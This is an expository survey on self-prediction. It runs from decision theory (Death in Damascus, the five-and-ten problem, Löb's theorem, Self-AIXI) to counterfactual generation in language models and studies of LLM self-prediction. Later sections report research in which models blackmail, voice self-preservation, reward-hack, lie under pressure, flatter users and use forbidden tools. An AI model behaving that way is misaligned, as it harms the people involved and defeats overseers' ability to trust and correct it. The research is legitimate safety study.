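- Being certain that she won't choose the white wine does not make her unable to choose it.

Levi acknowledges that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates. Without that assumption, step 2 fails, and his case depends on whether probabilities for one's own options have any use.

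### What the probabilities could be for

Spohn thought the probabilities a decision maker assigns to her own acts have no use, because she picks the act she likes most, however probable she thinks it is. Levi agrees, and calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation.

Rabinowicz replies that an agent's probabilities for her own choices could help her decide how much thought to give each option, since an unattractive option she is unlikely to choose deserves little of her time. He also asks why she should discard these probabilities when she starts deliberating, since any good evidence she had yesterday about today's choice does not disappear. Hájek adds that her probabilities naturally change while she deliberates. If she is choosing between two universities and one raises its salary offer by $10,000, her probability of accepting that offer goes up.

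Giving up these probabilities also means giving up many others. If an event E is more likely given act A than otherwise, the laws of probability imply

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)],

so an agent who has the three probabilities on the right also has a probability for A. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq when his wife would worry about Iraq. Suppose he thinks she would worry with probability 0.9 if he went to Iraq and 0.1 if he didn't. If he also thinks it 30% likely that she will worry, he is committed to a probability of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 of choosing Iraq. The strong thesis would therefore forbid him to have any probability for his wife's worrying.

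The same applies to the player in the Prisoner's Dilemma who thinks that her identical twin is 50% likely to cooperate, 95% given that she cooperates and 5% given that she defects. Her probability for her own cooperation must then be (0.5 − 0.05)/0.9 = 0.5. The strong thesis therefore forbids the 50% for her twin, which was used in the calculation that recommended defecting, but allows the 95% and the 5%, which were the only probabilities used in the one that recommended cooperating. Levi welcomes such consequences. He holds that such problems, as philosophers usually state them, are not proper decision problems, and that causal decision theory is mistaken wherever it depends on them.

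James Joyce, who defends causal decision theory, allows an agent to assign probabilities to her own acts while she is deciding. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2007), he argues that an agent's beliefs about what she is about to do are closely tied to the causes of her doing it. Making up her mind creates evidence that outweighs earlier correlations, so she is free to believe what she wants about her act. For example, someone who has broken nine resolutions out of ten need not conclude that she will break this one.

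Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think that Joyce and Levi disagree mostly about words. Joyce counts as a belief what Levi would call an intention, and both allow a deliberating agent to set aside evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price also point out that one can easily build an agent that has probabilities for its own acts. It could carry a digital assistant that forecasts those acts, and use the assistant's probabilities wherever it has none of its own. Whether deliberation excludes prediction thus depends on how one models the agent.

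### Models without self-prediction

Bonanno (2018), in *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games*, again uses no counterfactuals. His models satisfy both theses because a player who is about to move doesn't rule out any of her acts or assign them probabilities. An act is irrational only if she believes that its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. If she thinks that stopping would give her 1 and continuing would give her 0 or 2, either act is rational. If she were sure that continuing would give her 2, stopping would be irrational, but she would still consider it possible that she will stop.

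These models can show whether a player is right about the result of the act she takes, but not whether she is right about the other acts, which would require a closest-state function. Bonanno considers games in which nobody moves twice. Suppose that at every point the game reaches, the player who moves is rational, has no false beliefs about the result of the act she takes, and is certain what each act would lead to. He proves that the players then reach the outcome of some Nash equilibrium. That outcome may depend on an empty threat, because play never tests a player's beliefs about the acts she avoids.

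### Predictions that defeat or fulfil themselves

Self-predictions matter most when they affect the choice. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a machine that predicts what Bob will do and shows him the prediction. Bob always tries to do the opposite, so the prediction will be wrong whenever he succeeds. Bob could also play both roles himself, if he is good at predicting his own choices and inclined to do the opposite of what he predicts.

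The Death in Damascus case has the same structure, but the agent has ordinary motives. She is in Damascus and can stay or travel to Aleppo. Death will wait in one of the two cities, and he is very good at predicting where she will be. Survival adds 10 to her utility and the journey subtracts 1. Let q be the probability she gives to going to Aleppo, and suppose Death waits there with probability q.

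| | Death waits in Aleppo (probability q) | Death waits in Damascus (probability 1 − q) |
|---|---|---|
| **She goes to Aleppo** | −1 | 9 |
| **She stays in Damascus** | 10 | 0 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its payoff in each situation the act can't influence, weighted by the probability of that situation. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, writes this as U(A) = Σ P(K)u(A, K). Here K is the city where Death waits, so

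- U(Aleppo) = −q + 9(1 − q) = 9 − 10q
- U(Damascus) = 10q.

If she is certain that she will stay, q is 0, so Aleppo is worth 9 and Damascus 0, and she should go instead. If she is certain that she will go, q is 1, so Aleppo is worth −1 and Damascus 10, and she should stay instead. The two cities are equally good only when 9 − 10q = 10q, at q = 0.45, where each is worth 4.5.

Rabinowicz argues from this example that self-predictions play a role in deliberation, because without them we couldn't explain why the agent keeps changing her mind. Brian Skyrms developed this idea into a theory. As Hájek describes it, an agent assigns probabilities to her options and calculates their expected payoffs. She then raises the probability of each option that does better than her present mixture, and repeats the process. If her probability of going to Aleppo starts at q = 0.2, Aleppo is worth 7 and Damascus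 2, so she raises q. At q = 0.7 the values are 2 and 7, so she lowers it. If her adjustments are small enough, she approaches 0.45 from either side, which makes this prediction stable.

She still has to go or stay. Frank Arntzenius, whose theory Hájek also describes, thinks that rational deliberation can end with probabilities like these, and calls this a mixed decision. But if she finds herself on the road to Aleppo and updates on that, q rises towards 1 and she will want to turn back. She would keep her prediction of 0.45 if she let a random device choose for her and Death could predict only the device's odds.

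A prediction is consistent if an agent who believed it could then choose with exactly those probabilities. Any option it gives a positive probability must therefore be among the best, given the prediction. With two options, at least one consistent prediction exists if the expected payoffs change continuously with q and the agent can choose with any probabilities when the options tie. Let D(q) be the expected payoff of going minus that of staying.

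- If D(0) is zero or negative, staying is best for an agent who is sure she will stay, so q = 0 is consistent.
- If D(1) is zero or positive, q = 1 is consistent in the same way.
- Otherwise D is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it is zero somewhere in between, and that value of q is consistent.

The fixed-point theorem that John Nash used to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium gives the same result when there are more options. Bob has no consistent prediction because he doesn't meet the first condition. His preference jumps from one act to the other as the prediction changes, so no prediction makes him indifferent.

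There can also be several consistent predictions. If Death is replaced by a friend who is just as good at predicting her, and meeting the friend is worth 10, then going to Aleppo is worth 10q − 1 and staying is worth 10(1 − q). If she is sure she will stay, staying is worth 10 and going −1, so she stays. If she is sure she will go, going is worth 9 and staying 0, so she goes. A third consistent prediction, q = 0.55, is unstable because any small change pushes her further from it. If she starts above 0.55, she ends up in Aleppo with 9 instead of 10, even though going is the correct choice given her final beliefs.

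### The five-and-ten problem

A program that can prove facts about its own output can get stuck with a worse choice even when nobody is predicting it. Suppose it can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It has its own source code and the rules of the situation, and it reasons in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Write A for the bill it takes and U for the money it gets. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* contains a version of the following program:

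*Look for a proof of a statement of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x is greater than y. If you find one, take the five. Otherwise take the ten.*

This may not be safe, even though nobody expects a proof that the five is better. Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0", and suppose for now that the search has no limit.

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the five, because 5 is greater than 0.
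2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is a material conditional, and it is true because "A = 10" is false. P is therefore true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the source code and the rules of the situation, so the formal system can reproduce them. It can prove "if P is provable, then P".
4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P.
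5. P therefore has a proof, and the program takes the five.

Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, is surprising because "if P is provable, then P" seems harmless for any P. The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Standard methods for constructing self-referring sentences guarantee that such a sentence exists.

- Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too. The system can also prove that L is provable, since it can check the proof. Combining the two, it can prove P.
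- By step 3, if P is provable then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true. But this is just what L states, so the system has now proved L.
- Since L is provable, the system can prove that it is, and P follows.

Löb's theorem implies that P is provable and the program takes the five. This rules out the better outcome, in which P is not provable and the program takes the ten. Without the theorem, both outcomes might seem consistent, as in the example with the friend.

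Because the program never takes the ten, P and "if A = 10 then U = 10" are both true as material conditionals. But the counterfactual belief that it would get nothing if it took the ten is false. A program that treats P as a guide to what would happen acts on that false belief, so it never takes the ten and never gets the evidence against it. The sender in Halpern and Moses's first program also relied on a material conditional, but no behaviour satisfied that program, whereas a behaviour that wastes $5 satisfies this one.

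A closest-state function would fix the problem if one could say which state is closest. But a deterministic program's output is a mathematical fact, so the same code could take the ten only in a state where some arithmetic came out differently. There is no agreed account of what else would be different in that state.

### Repairs and their costs

One fix is for the program to act at random occasionally. If it takes each bill with some small probability regardless of what it has proved, it can't prove that it will leave the ten, and it can learn from experience what the ten is worth. But it will then sometimes do things it has good reason to avoid, which is serious if one of the options is disastrous.

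An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from its random acts. Suppose an agent plans to cooperate in Bonanno's Prisoner's Dilemma, but defects at random in one round out of a hundred. Its opponent can predict the agent's plans but not its random acts, and copies whatever the agent plans. The opponent therefore cooperates when the agent defects at random, and the agent earns 3. These data are accurate only for unplanned defections. If the agent concludes that planned defections also earn 3 and starts to plan them, the opponent defects too and the agent gets 1.

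Another repair makes the program behave like Bob. It first searches for a proof that it will not take the ten, and takes the ten if it finds one. It does the same for the five. If the formal system proves only truths, neither proof can exist, because the program would make its conclusion false. P also becomes unprovable, because the rules of the situation imply that if A = 10 then U = 10, so a proof of P would yield a proof that the program does not take the ten. Step 1 now fails, because a program that could prove P would take the ten.

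With this repair, the program can never prove in advance what it will do. The repair also depends on the system having no errors. If a faulty axiom let the program prove that it would not drive off a cliff, it would do so. If the program searches only for proofs up to a certain length, the limit must be higher for proofs about its own choice than for proofs about payoffs. Otherwise it could find a proof of P but miss the slightly longer proof that it won't take the ten.

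Limiting the search can also fix the problem by itself. The proof that the ten is worth $10 is short because it follows directly from the rules, while the proof of P has to describe the program and use Löb's theorem. A program that stops searching early will not find the proof of P and will take the ten. With a high enough limit the problem returns, because there is a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. The fix therefore works only if the proof of what the options are worth is shorter than the proof of P. In a complicated situation, the program might need a long search to find the first proof, and a limit high enough for that could also be high enough to find the second.

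### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Other researchers have designed agents that learn about their own behaviour by observing it. They started from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that can learn to act in any computable environment. AIXI gives more weight to simpler hypotheses about its environment, updates the weights as it learns, and searches through all possible futures for the best plan. It treats its own acts as free inputs and assigns them no probabilities, as Spohn and Levi would recommend.

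Elliot Catt and colleagues defined a variant called Self-AIXI in 2023. It also has hypotheses about its own policy, the rule by which it chooses its acts, and updates them each time it acts. For each available act, it calculates the total reward it would expect if it took that act now and later acted as it predicts it will. It takes the act with the highest total. This fits Levi's distinction between present and future choices, because the comparison depends on the agent's predictions of its later acts but not on the probability it gives to its present act.

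Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI, under certain assumptions. One is that the hypotheses it considers include its actual policy, with some positive initial weight. The agent's predictions of its own actions then become accurate along the path it actually follows. They may remain inaccurate for situations it never enters, so the result also needs an assumption about those situations.

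For example, suppose the agent can take a payoff of 1 now and finish, or wait and then choose between payoffs of 3 and 0. If it waited, it would compare the two and choose 3. But let r be the probability it now assigns to choosing 3 if it waits. It expects 3r from waiting, so if r is below 1/3, it takes the 1. However often it faces the same choice, it never waits, so it never observes what it would do after waiting.

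In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, agents use a single set of hypotheses to predict both what they will observe and what they will do, so they treat themselves as part of the world they are learning about. An agent's own act can therefore be evidence about other agents that run similar algorithms. Such agents can cooperate where agents that treat their acts as free inputs would not, much as the player with a twin could expect more from cooperating than from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues show that idealized agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of each other.

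For such results, an agent's hypotheses have to include agents that are as complex as itself and are predicting it. Benja Fallenstein and colleagues showed in 2015 how this could be possible, using a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about the probable output of programs that can consult it. The oracle avoids contradiction by answering at random in borderline cases, just as the traveller in Damascus could avoid it by letting a random device choose for her. No real computer can run these ideal agents exactly.

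An agent with a single set of hypotheses evaluates an act by what it expects to observe given that it takes that act. If every finite history has positive probability, it never has to divide by zero. But its estimate for an act it never takes still depends on the weights it started with. Suppose it has two hypotheses about the bills. Under both, it takes the five with probability 0.999 each time, and the five is worth $5. The ten is worth $10 under the first hypothesis, which has weight 0.4, and nothing under the second, which has weight 0.6. The agent expects 0.4 × 10 = $4 from the ten, so it takes the five. Both hypotheses give this choice and its $5 payoff the same probability, so their weights stay at 0.4 and 0.6 however many times it takes the five.

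## What a language model would have said instead

A deterministic program that takes the five could have taken the ten only if some arithmetic had come out differently. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it could have given another answer without any change in mathematics. But it could have arrived at that answer in several ways, and they lead to different states.

### How a model produces an answer

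Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe how a language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. Each step has two parts:

1. A neural network takes the text so far, called the context, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are numbers set during training.
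2. A sampler picks one token at random, using those probabilities, and adds it to the context.

The steps repeat until the sampler picks a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how random the text is. Near zero, the sampler almost always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures, it uses random numbers, called the *noise*, which usually come from a deterministic program whose results only look random.

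The weights, the context and the noise together determine the output. A full description of a language model's state would therefore include all three, much as Halpern and Pass included in a state whatever determines how the other players would respond. (The research on language models does not use their closest-state function, so this comparison and the later ones with it go beyond what the papers claim.)

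### Four ways to get another answer

Suppose someone asks a model for its favourite colour, and it replies that it is blue. What if it had answered "purple"?

| Way to get "purple" | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Force the output, by replacing "blue" with "purple" and letting the model continue | weights, prompt, text before the replacement | one token, and through it the text that follows |
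| Change the prompt until the model answers "purple" | weights | the context from the start |
| Redraw the random numbers until "purple" comes up | weights, prompt | the noise |
| Change the weights until the model prefers purple | prompt | potentially the probabilities in every context |

Any change other than redrawing the random numbers also requires deciding whether to keep the original ones. In an illustration by Chatzi and colleagues, the model's original answer said that blue is the colour of the sea. When "purple" replaces "blue", the model thanks the user for asking if the random numbers are redrawn, and says that purple is the colour of lavender if they are kept.

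Forcing can produce text that the model would almost never write, whereas redrawing can only produce text it might have written anyway. But if both methods put the same words in the context, the probabilities for what follows are the same, because the model has no memory apart from the text, and its earlier noise gives no further information about the next token. In the three-move game, by contrast, Bob had to ask whether Alice's surprising move was a slip or part of a plan.

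The choice of words still matters. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that reason in writing before acting, in a scenario where the models sometimes blackmail someone. The researchers tried to prevent the blackmail by inserting sentences into the reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt or ethical concerns. Some were handwritten or came from other runs. For the rest, the researchers had the model generate many possible sentences at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning.

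The sentences that the model generated on the spot had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail entirely. The other sentences had effects close to zero. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5% of the handwritten sentences left the nearby reasoning unchanged, compared with 11.4% of those generated on the spot. Identical words would have had identical effects, so the difference must come from the wording and how well it fitted the text before it. We therefore can't say what would have happened if the model had expressed doubt without specifying how it expressed it.

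A model can also undo a deviation. When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence, the model often expressed the same idea later, so they resampled until the idea no longer appeared. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected whether the model chose blackmail.

Changing a single token can change the outcome. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) describes a method that swaps one token at a time and regenerates the text after it. The paper calls a token a forking token if swapping it leads to a very different outcome.

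### A two-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, A and B. In the actual context, A had probability 0.7, and the sampler picked it. In an altered context, A would have had probability 0.4. Would the sampler still have picked A?

Two samplers can choose between tokens A and B by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1. Each lists the tokens in some order, then picks the first if u is below that token's probability and the second otherwise. One sampler always lists A first. The other lists the more probable token first, which is A in the actual context and B in the altered one.

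| u | Actual context, either sampler | Altered context, A listed first | Altered context, more probable token first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | A | A | B |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | A | B | B |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | A | B | A |
| 0.7 to 1 | B | B | A |

Since the sampler picked A, u is below 0.7. If the sampler always lists A first, it would still have picked A when u is below 0.4, which has probability 0.4/0.7 = 4/7. If it lists the more probable token first, it would have picked A only when u is between 0.6 and 0.7, which has probability 0.1/0.7 = 1/7.

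No sampler can go outside this range. The probability of picking A in both contexts can't be above 0.4, the smaller of the two probabilities, or below 0.7 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.1. If the sampler drew a separate random number for each context, the probability of picking A in the second context, given that it picked A in the first, would be 0.4, because the draws would be independent.

Both samplers pick A in 70% of runs in the actual context and 40% in the altered one, so you couldn't tell them apart by counting outputs, however many runs you observed. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for models that predict the outcomes of actions, and adds that more data or a larger model would not help. Inferring the noise from what happened does not help either, unless you also know what outcome the same noise would have produced under a different action.

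The range can be even wider. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives an example in which two descriptions of a sampler agree on all the output probabilities, but one implies that the output would certainly have been different and the other implies that it would certainly have been the same.

If we know the sampler and the noise, there is no uncertainty left. At u = 0.65, the sampler that lists A first would have picked B, and the other would have picked A. What this run would have produced is therefore well defined in the sense that a full specification gives exactly one answer, but not in the sense that the output probabilities determine it. (Whether a model could report the answer is a separate question.)

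### Keeping the noise fixed

Chatzi and colleagues answer such questions by specifying the sampler and reusing its noise. Their sampler is based on the Gumbel-Max trick, named after a distribution that statisticians use to model extreme values:

1. For each token t, draw a random number g(t) from the Gumbel distribution.
2. Add it to the logarithm of the token's probability, which gives the score log p(t) + g(t).
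3. Pick the token with the highest score. Each token wins with exactly its probability p(t).
4. Save the state of the random number generator, so that the same numbers can be produced again.

To find out what the model would have written if the text had been different, researchers edit the text, let the network compute new probabilities, and pick each later token using the noise originally drawn for that position. Reusing the random seed is not enough, because feeding in part of the earlier answer changes the length of the input, so the random numbers no longer match their original positions.

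This sampler has a property called *counterfactual stability*. If it picked A, it would switch to B only if the change multiplied B's probability by a larger factor than A's. This is because the change adds the logarithm of each token's factor to its score, so if A's factor is at least as large as B's, A still beats B. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, A's probability rises from 0.6 to 0.7, so a sampler that picked A would certainly pick it again. With a fresh draw, it would pick B 30% of the time.

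In the two-token example, stability alone determines the answer. B becomes more probable in the altered context, so no run that produced B would have switched to A. The 40% of runs that produce A in the altered context must all come from the 70% that produced A in the actual one, which gives 40/70, or 4/7. With more than two tokens, stable samplers can give different answers.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on two small open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They took answers to 2,000 questions, replaced a random token in each, once in the first half and once in the second, and regenerated the text after it. Across the settings they tried, the new text was closer to the original when they reused the old noise than when they drew fresh noise. On Llama, they also tried a sampler that works through a fixed list of tokens, like the one that always lists A first.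 Reusing the noise again kept the text closer to the original, but not as close as with the Gumbel sampler, so the choice of sampler affects the counterfactual text in practice.

Even with the noise fixed, small edits can have large effects. In one story, Captain Lyra finds a treasure and realises she has lost everyone she loved. When Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve, the story began the same way, but the captain wished for her lost love to return and he did. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the story's last few words.

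They also had Llama invent census records and changed each person's sex. Most men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most women the same or a higher income if they had been men, although the two groups had equal median incomes. Sampling with fresh noise would give the same average effect over enough runs, but which individuals would have earned more or less depends on the sampler.

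Researchers can also use shared noise to compare different models. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), this requires up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions on standard tests. However, it changes some win rates from side-by-side comparisons of two models' answers. A model's average score depends only on its own output probabilities, but a win rate also depends on which answers occur together.

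### Changing the weights

Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, use the same kind of sampler but change the model instead of the text. They can also start from a sentence whose noise nobody recorded. Many noise values could have produced that sentence, so they randomly draw a set that gives each observed token the highest score, then run the altered model with that noise.

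Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to check whether common ways of altering a model have side effects. One edit was meant to make GPT2-XL, an older model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and another to make it place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. Ideally, such edits would leave unrelated sentences unchanged. But when the researchers tested sentences that began with the first words of Wikipedia sentences, the counterfactual versions differed from the originals by 10–15% on a measure of how much the text had changed. These edits were still the most precise of the alterations they tested. Training Llama 3 to follow instructions had odder effects, such as turning a weightlifter into a squash player.

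The edit did not always work on its target either. Of 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% had counterfactual versions that placed it in Rome, and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details also changed, such as the museum's founder, who in one sentence went from Bernard le Gendre in 1308 to Pope Hadrian in 1108. Some of this may be because early changes lead to later ones, since each new token changes the context for the next.

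Changing the weights is therefore a poor way to represent a deviation in a single answer. It is like supposing that the cautious firm sues and finding that its estimate of a leak has also changed.

### Should the noise carry over?

Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice of sampler partly by citing a model of human choice that Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. In that model, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and a person chooses the option with the highest total. Ravfogel and colleagues show that if a language model with more than two tokens chooses tokens this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for each token, the noise must be Gumbel. They acknowledge that other samplers are possible.

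Beckers thinks the sampler should not matter. To find out what a model might have said to a different prompt, he would run it on that prompt, which gives 0.4 in the two-token example. He argues that a language model is meant to be a set of probabilities, and that how a computer draws from them is incidental. If the noise depended on the time of day, what the model would have said to another prompt could differ from what it would have said to that prompt a day later, but most users don't care about that difference.

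Beckers also objects that the Gumbel sampler introduces preferences that stability does not require. In his example, there are three possible outputs, and a change of prompt rules out the one that occurred. The other two then have probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, but the Gumbel sampler gives them 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers can impose stability without choosing a sampler, by excluding the outputs that stability forbids and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. He connects this method to imaging, and he connects his general approach to Lewis's closest worlds.

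Beckers is right about questions about the model in general, but his rule is awkward for questions about a particular run. Suppose 1,000 outputs are equally likely both before and after a trivial change to the prompt. By his rule, there is a 99.9% chance that the output would have been different, even though the change altered none of the probabilities. Lewis held that if he had looked in his empty pocket, it would still have been empty. If someone recorded the noise, it is a fact about the run in the same way, and changing the prompt gives no reason to change it.

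Reusing the noise can preserve the number of the option a model chose without preserving what the choice meant. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, imagine a game in which a model meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If it had met a lion, option 2 would have meant facing the lion. Reusing the noise makes the model more likely to pick option 2 again, even though its first choice was cautious.

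Their solution is to classify acts by meaning, for instance as cautious or courageous, and to carry over the class instead of the token. They tested this on 250 short biographies, using a version of GPT2-XL altered to write about women instead of men. The most probable profession differed from the original in 4% of cases with their method and in 40% with the token method. The improvement is large, but the test measures the feature they chose to preserve. Someone who cared about another feature would choose different classes and get different counterfactuals.

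When a model acts in the world, a counterfactual has to keep the world's noise fixed as well as the model's. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, had Llama 3 configure a simulated mobile network and asked what would have happened if the operator had worded the request differently. They reused the model's recorded noise but had to infer the network's noise from how it had behaved. Their estimates of data speeds had an average error of 0.15, compared with 0.28 for running the whole system again with fresh noise. They could measure these errors because their "real" network was a simulation, which they could replay with the same random seed.

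## How well language models predict their own behaviour

Researchers can ask a language model how it would respond to another prompt, then run it on that prompt to check its answer. The answer is a self-prediction, a forecast of the model's own behaviour in a situation it is not currently in. Most of the research is about whether these forecasts use information that an outside observer of the model would lack.

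### Training a model to predict itself

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that later work builds on. Suppose a model gets the prompt "What is the next country? Laos, Peru, Fiji" and answers "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. The correct prediction is "o". They ask about a property of the answer because a model asked for the whole answer could ignore the hypothetical wording and simply respond to the prompt. The model has to predict without writing out any reasoning.

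Models were bad at predicting their own behaviour without specific training. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and its accuracy on new kinds of task rose to 49.4%.

The improvement could have come entirely from patterns in those examples. To check, the researchers trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model's predictions about itself relied only on those examples, the second model should predict the first model's behaviour equally well.

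| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of another model trained on the same record |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is generally the more capable of the two, yet it predicted Llama far less accurately than Llama predicted itself.

In another experiment, the researchers took a model that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it further to change that behaviour, without any examples of self-prediction. The model's later predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

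Binder and colleagues suggest that the model may compute its answer internally and then read the property from it. This would explain why the models could not predict properties of long outputs, such as a story. The training also did not help them with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves. Even on the simple tasks, about half of the predictions were wrong.

### The similarity objection

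GPT-4o might predict Llama's behaviour badly just because the two models differ in training data and design. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a nearly identical model does. The study used 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights.

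They measured each model's preferences in two ways, using pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. First, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two sentences. Second, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured one answer. They then checked how well each model's answers tracked its own probabilities and those of every other model.

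A model's answers tracked its own probabilities no better than they tracked those of its near-copies. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers tracked the other's probabilities, but there was no extra advantage when the two were the same model, as there should have been if models had special access to their own probabilities. Even within a single model, the correlation between answers and probabilities on the grammar questions never exceeded 0.25. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result.

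This does not refute Binder and colleagues. Song and her co-authors did no fine-tuning, and they acknowledge that other models or settings might still show the effect they did not find. Their questions were also about English rather than about the model, and a model can judge whether a sentence is grammatical without estimating how likely it would be to write that sentence. But their objection still applies to the earlier experiment, because training two very different models on the same record does not make them equally able to use it.

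Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, proposed a stricter standard, under which a process counts as introspection only if it is more reliable than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Someone who learns that she has a fever by reading a thermometer has not introspected, since anyone could have read it. The researchers had four models write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting was. Their judgements were no more accurate than chance, or than those of other models that read the same sentences.

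Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others. He attributes this to a model's access to the abstractions it has learned, and denies that it shows explicit awareness of how the model processes information. On this reading, the two sets of results are compatible, because similar models have learned similar abstractions and should therefore predict each other well.

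Lindsey also found a case in which a model's view of what it would have said depends partly on what it computed earlier, and not only on working out the answer afresh. He forced a random word into a model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually replied that it was an accident. But when, before the forced reply, he inserted a pattern of internal activity associated with the word, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 more often accepted the word as intended. In Opus 4.1, inserting the pattern after the reply had no such effect. Such abilities are unreliable. In another of Lindsey's tests, the same two models detected an inserted concept only about 20% of the time.

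### A forecast of AI assistants in general

Developers care more about whether a model would lie or break rules than about the second character of its answer, and the evidence is mixed on whether a model's statements about itself help predict such behaviour. In its survey of earlier work, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) cites papers from the same year that found that stated preferences predict behaviour in particular settings, and others that found persistent gaps between stated preferences and behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar argue that such comparisons lack a baseline, since a model might describe its behaviour correctly only because most AI assistants behave that way.

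Their study covers nine evaluations:

| Evaluation | Behaviour it measures |
|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | deciding differently about people from different demographic groups |
| PropensityBench | using a forbidden tool under pressure |
| Capability | answering exam questions correctly |
| Sycophancy | giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees |
| Reward hacking | picking an answer it believes is wrong because it earns more points |
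| τ² policy | breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer |
| τ² transfer | handing that customer over to a human |
| MASK | lying under pressure |
| Agentic misalignment | blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die |

The test covered twelve entries from six companies. Six were small or mid-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered twice, once with written reasoning before the answer and once without.

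Each evaluation has several conditions, such as the different exam subjects in the sycophancy test. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model showed the behaviour in each condition, and asked it to predict those rates. They then calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, which is 1 if they line up perfectly and 0 if the predictions are no guide to where the behaviour is more common. The average correlations were as follows:

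| Information given | Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | the model, about itself | +0.04 |
| A description of the situation | the model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | the model, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | +0.28 |
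| The exact test items | the model, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | the model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | average of the other models' predictions about themselves | +0.35 |
| The other models' measured behaviour | average of their rates | +0.53 |

When given only a description, models often predicted that they would never show the behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject, so its predictions could not identify the subjects in which it gave up correct answers more often.

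The models predicted their own behaviour better when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the exact items, scoring +0.24. They did just as well, at +0.28, when asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do with the same items. The difference is within the margin of error, so the test provides no evidence that asking a model about itself adds anything, even though +0.24 alone would suggest modest self-knowledge.

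The average of the other models' answers did better still, at +0.35, even though each of those models was predicting its own behaviour. Some of this advantage could come from averaging, which cancels out individual models' errors. A fairer comparison uses one model's predictions at a time. These fitted that model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25.

A model's record was no more useful to the model itself than to other models. When six of the models read each other's records as well as their own, they scored +0.24 when predicting their own behaviour and +0.25 when predicting the others'.

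### How much there was to know

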